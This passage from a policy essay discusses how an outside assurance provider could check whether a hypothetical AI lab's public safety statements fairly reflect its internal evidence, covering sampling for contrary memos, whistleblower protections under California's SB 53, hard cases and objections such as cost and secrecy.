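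Finally, the provider asks Alder to close the gap between the statement and the evidence. Alder could publish this instead:

> Three of our four evaluations found no meaningful help for novices. In a small trial of a version without refusal training, 12 of 30 people using the model completed a key laboratory step, compared with 5 of 30 without it. We believe our safeguards make the risk low in practice. The scientist who ran the trial disagreed and recommended delaying the release.

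Readers can now see what the managers and the biologist still disagree about. If Alder refused to change the statement, the provider would have to give a qualified conclusion, approving the other statements "except for" this one. If the problem affected most of Alder's claims, the provider would give an adverse conclusion on all of them.

The same procedure works for exaggeration. If Alder published only the novice trial, to convince military customers that its model was powerful, the provider would object that Alder had left out the other three tests.

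### What each level of assurance could cover

A provider giving limited assurance could carry out every step, but some of them only lightly:

| Step | Limited assurance | Reasonable assurance |
|---|---|---|
| List the claims | Formal documents and prominent interviews | Also testimony, sales material and senior staff's social media posts |
| Fix the date and define the records | In full | In full |
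| Test completeness | Ask managers and check the list of tests against one separate record | Check it against computing, payment and access records, and search staff messages |
| Match claims to evidence | Trace the main claims to results | Trace every material claim, and examine the underlying data |
| Record dissent | Read internal complaints and interview the people who ran the tests | Also interview other current and former staff whom the provider chooses |
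| Judge materiality, resolve gaps and report | In full, on the evidence found | In full, on the evidence found |

Limited assurance is poorly suited to the completeness step, because the provider states only that nothing came to its attention, and it could say the same if the lab had hidden a memo well. A provider could still usefully give limited assurance on a short list of claims, as long as its report describes its searches.

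A limited assurance conclusion for Alder might read:

> We used the criteria in Appendix B to compare the 14 statements in Appendix A with Alder's internal evidence as of March 31. Based on the work described below, nothing has come to our attention to suggest that the statements, together or separately, fail to reflect that evidence fairly in any material respect.

For reasonable assurance, the provider would commit itself to a positive opinion:

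> In our opinion, the 14 statements in Appendix A fairly reflect, in all material respects, the internal evidence that Alder held on March 31, judged by the criteria in Appendix B.

Both reports should continue with the same warning:

> We give no opinion on whether the statements are true, whether Alder's models are safe or whether Alder followed its safety framework. Our conclusion does not apply to models or safeguards that Alder introduced after March 31.

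### Finding a contrary document

Auditors often test a random sample. This works well when problems are common, as in DWS's research notes, but a contrary memo about AI risk may be the only one of its kind. If one of 1,000 documents is a contrary memo, a provider that reads 60 at random has a 6% chance of finding it. To have a 95% chance, it would have to read 950.

A sample is more likely to include a contrary document if there are more of them. With 20 among the 1,000, a sample of 60 has about a 71% chance of including at least one. The provider would need a sample of roughly 140 to raise that chance to 95%.

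Lawyers face the same problem in discovery, when each side in a lawsuit has to hand over relevant documents. Blair and Maron tested a system holding roughly 350,000 pages and found that it retrieved less than 20% of the documents relevant to a particular search (*An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*). The searchers believed they were finding more than 75% (Blair, *Full Text Retrieval*, 1986).

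Search tools have improved a great deal since then. According to *Probably Reasonable Search in eDiscovery* (2022), studies have consistently found machine-learning review more accurate than human reviewers or simple keyword searches. It still usually misses some relevant documents. In one case the paper describes, lawyers had to read many documents before they realized that "chocolates" was code for "bribe". The paper also argues that the documents a search misses seldom contain topics absent from those it finds. This is reassuring if a dozen engineers discussed the same failed test, but less so if the only evidence is one person's memo.

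A provider can check a search by sampling the documents the search rejected. According to *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021), some lawyers have had an "odd fixation" on samples of 2,399 documents because that size gives a margin of error of 2 percentage points at 95% confidence. If the search rejected 1 million documents, 2% is 20,000. Even if none of the 2,399 were relevant, the full million could contain about 1,250 that were (3 ÷ 2,399 × 1 million). *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) complains that vendors and commentators have "grossly exaggerated" how accurately anyone can estimate recall by sampling.

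An AI model can now read every document in a collection, so providers have less need to sample. But it can't read files it never receives, such as the transcripts Anthropic's scan for cybersecurity incidents missed at first. A provider should also avoid relying on a lab's own model to decide which of the lab's records are embarrassing.

Targeted searches are more efficient because the provider starts by identifying who would know if a claim were false. For Alder, the provider would read the testing team's messages from the weeks before the release and look for deleted runs, changed thresholds and requests for more time. It would also ask why Alder had stopped using a test it had run on earlier models.

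Interviews can be even more efficient. Suppose six of the 12 people on Alder's testing team know about the memo. If the provider interviews three of the 12 at random and asks each whether anyone objected to the statement, the chance that none of the three knows about the memo is only about 9%. The provider could learn about the memo in an afternoon, as long as people answer honestly.

### Whistleblowers and SB 53

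Staff may not answer honestly if they fear for their jobs. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, studied a random sample of cases from public lists of notable whistleblowers. More than 90% of the whistleblowers were insiders, and between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation. Half made their first report inside the organization, but by their last report more than 80% had gone outside. Where the wrongdoing was ongoing and had a known end, it typically lasted about three years, and a lab could release many models in that time.

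The sample includes only successful cases, most of them famous, so the rates for whistleblowers in general may be quite different. But if many people complain internally first, a provider should read those complaints before it searches a million emails.

SB 53 should make such complaints easier to find. The text that AGORA reproduces requires large labs to give employees who work on the risk of serious safety incidents a way to report catastrophic dangers or violations of the law anonymously inside the company. The lab must give the person who reported a monthly update. Every quarter, it must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses. The provider could ask for these quarterly papers and compare them with what the lab published at the time.

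The law also makes retaliation harder to defend in court. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, for example, the lab must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Judges can order temporary relief before the case ends and make the lab pay a successful employee's legal fees.

SB 53 protects any employee who has reasonable cause to report to the attorney general that a lab has made a misleading statement about catastrophic risk, according to the Institute for Law and AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. The institute also identifies serious gaps. The law generally doesn't cover contractors, although labs often use them to attack and evaluate models. The state's penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, which is trivial for a company with $500 million in revenue, but an employee can also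 sue for damages.

Before the law passed, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) raised the question of whether to cover contractors. It noted that broader coverage could improve accountability but might require companies to set up more reporting channels and legal arrangements. The case for covering contractors is strong when the goal is to verify that a lab's statements match its internal evidence, because a contractor may well be the person who saw a test result that contradicts those statements.

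A more important gap is that SB 53 does not list outside assurance providers among those to whom employees can safely report, so an employee who told the provider about a hidden test might lack the law's protection. Until legislators fix this, the engagement contract should forbid retaliation against employees and contractors, and let both speak to the provider without their managers present.

Some labs voluntarily promise to protect staff who report concerns. Microsoft's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), offers staff reporting channels with protection from retaliation and an option to remain anonymous. An assurance provider can test such a promise by asking how many reports came in and what happened to the people who made them. If a large lab has had no reports, its staff may not trust the channel.

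### Hard cases

#### Staff who disagree

Researchers often disagree about catastrophic risk, and a lab could not publish every objection. The provider should press the lab to disclose a disagreement when the dissenters produced the evidence the public statement relies on, when they cite important evidence it omits, or when a substantial share of the relevant staff agree with them. Alder's biologist qualifies because the public statement omitted the novice trial, but a billing engineer who simply finds the project frightening would not.

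A single average can hide disagreement among a lab's experts. Suppose five forecasters at a lab put the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 10,000, 1 in 5,000, 1 in 2,000, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 50. The median is 1 in 2,000, but the mean is about 1 in 230, almost entirely because of one person's estimate. The lab could publish either figure as the view of its experts. To reflect the evidence fairly, it should publish the range, which it can do without naming the outlier.

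#### A chief executive speaking personally

If a chief executive gives an interview and calls the views in it personal, the provider should still check any factual claims about the company. For example, "I've seen our test results, and I'm not worried" implies something about the results, whereas "I think AI will probably turn out fine" is an opinion about the future.

For a pure opinion, the provider can compare the executive's public statements with what they have told the board or staff. A large difference would be worth reporting. But the provider should first check which systems and period each statement covers, because an executive can fear AI in general and still rate the current model as low risk.

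#### Evidence too dangerous to publish

Some contrary evidence, such as a transcript in which a model gives working instructions for a weapon, could help an attacker. The provider needs to see this evidence, but the public usually needs to know only that it exists and how it affects the claim. Alder could disclose that novices did better with the model without naming the laboratory step.

SB 53 similarly lets a lab redact required documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The lab must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. A provider could use that information to check whether a redacted detail was dangerous or merely embarrassing.

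Occasionally, even revealing that a result exists may be hazardous, because it would tell attackers that a particular method works. The lab can then stay silent on the subject, but it shouldn't publish a reassuring claim that the secret result contradicts. If the lab makes the claim anyway, the provider should refuse to give a clean conclusion, even if it cannot explain why in public. The provider also cannot give a clean conclusion if the lab won't let it see the evidence.

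#### A lab that sincerely believes something false

Suppose Alder had run no novice trial, but its other tests were careful and all its staff believed the model was harmless. If they were wrong, Alder's statement would be false but would still fairly reflect its evidence. The provider would therefore give a clean conclusion, and SB 53's good-faith exception would probably protect Alder.

This is a weakness of verified consistency, because a lab's most dangerous mistakes may be ones that nobody inside has noticed. Outside experts have to test the model themselves to look for such mistakes. But even a lab that sincerely believes a claim shouldn't state it confidently on almost no evidence. If Alder had run only the written exam, "our evaluations show" would exaggerate what it knew, and the provider should insist that Alder disclose how little it had tested.

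### Objections

#### Labs would write less down

A lab that expects an outside assurance provider to read its memos may discourage staff from writing them. Fewer written warnings would make the provider's job harder and, much worse, could make the lab less safe. The discussion of *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* shows that critics of the law's ban on misleading statements have a similar worry about what labs will say in public.

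Companies have known for decades that courts can obtain their documents, yet staff at Santos, Vanguard and Boeing still wrote things that later hurt their employers. Fear of discovery therefore does not stop all candid writing, but these cases cannot show how much it prevents, because there is no record of what people decided not to write.

The published criteria could reduce the incentive by requiring any lab that claims its tests showed low risk to keep the test logs, the decision paper and a register of objections. If the lab had none of these records, the provider would report that the claim lacked support, much as the SEC did with DWS. The provider should also treat well-documented disagreement as a sign of a healthy lab, and tell readers so.

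#### Secrets would leak

This is a serious concern because the records include research that competitors and foreign governments would like to steal. Brundage and colleagues report that at least two leading AI companies have already had research secrets stolen. They suggest methods that other industries use, such as having auditors work on the company's premises or on monitored devices. In mergers, companies use "clean teams", whose members may read a rival's confidential files but take no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict.

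Outsiders may eventually be able to evaluate a lab's systems using software and hardware that protect both sides' secrets. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried this, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

The added risk also depends on how many people can already see the material. Ten reviewers increase the number of readers by 2% if 500 employees already have access, but triple it if only five do. In the second case, the lab could reasonably insist on one or two reviewers with security clearances.

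#### Models change faster than reports

If a check takes ten weeks and the lab changes its model or safeguards every six, the conclusion will be out of date by the time the check is finished. Brundage and colleagues propose that audit conclusions list the assumptions they rest on and lapse automatically when an important one no longer holds. Alder's report could lapse when the company releases a new model, weakens a safeguard or discovers a serious incident.

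A provider with continuing access could check only the claims and evidence that had changed, and review matters that change more slowly, such as the complaints process, once a year. The public would still rely on old conclusions for some days or weeks after each change. A lab could shorten that period by telling the provider about releases in advance, as companies already do with their financial auditors before announcing results.

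#### A clean report would look like proof of safety

A lab could get a clean conclusion by truthfully announcing that its model was very dangerous and that it would release the model anyway. Many readers would still see "verified" beside the lab's name and assume that its models were safe, and the lab's marketing department would have an incentive to encourage that assumption.

The warning in the sample reports would help careful readers, but experience with the expectation gap suggests that others would skip it. The provider could also forbid the lab, by contract, to advertise the conclusion without printing the lab's own risk rating next to it, as in "Verified consistent with internal evidence. Alder rates the risk of catastrophic misuse as moderate." Some people would still misunderstand, but I think the benefit outweighs this because people already have to take a lab's rating on trust.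 The risk of misunderstanding is still a good reason not to design a badge.

#### It would cost too much

Reading 1 million documents by hand, at one minute each, would take almost 17,000 hours, or about nine years of one person's full-time work. AI tools and targeted searches should reduce this greatly. Going by the estimates for the higher AI Assurance Levels, an engagement with enough access for reasonable assurance might cost about $1 million to several million dollars a year.

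Even $5 million is 0.03% of the revenue Anthropic earned in the third quarter of 2026. For a lab that just meets SB 53's revenue threshold, it would be 1% of a year's revenue, a substantial expense, so smaller labs might start with limited assurance on their most important claims. The shortage of qualified people may be a bigger constraint than money. The few experts who can tell whether a biology trial contradicts a press release are also the people labs need to run the trial, and checking one lab's statements takes them away from testing models or improving safeguards.
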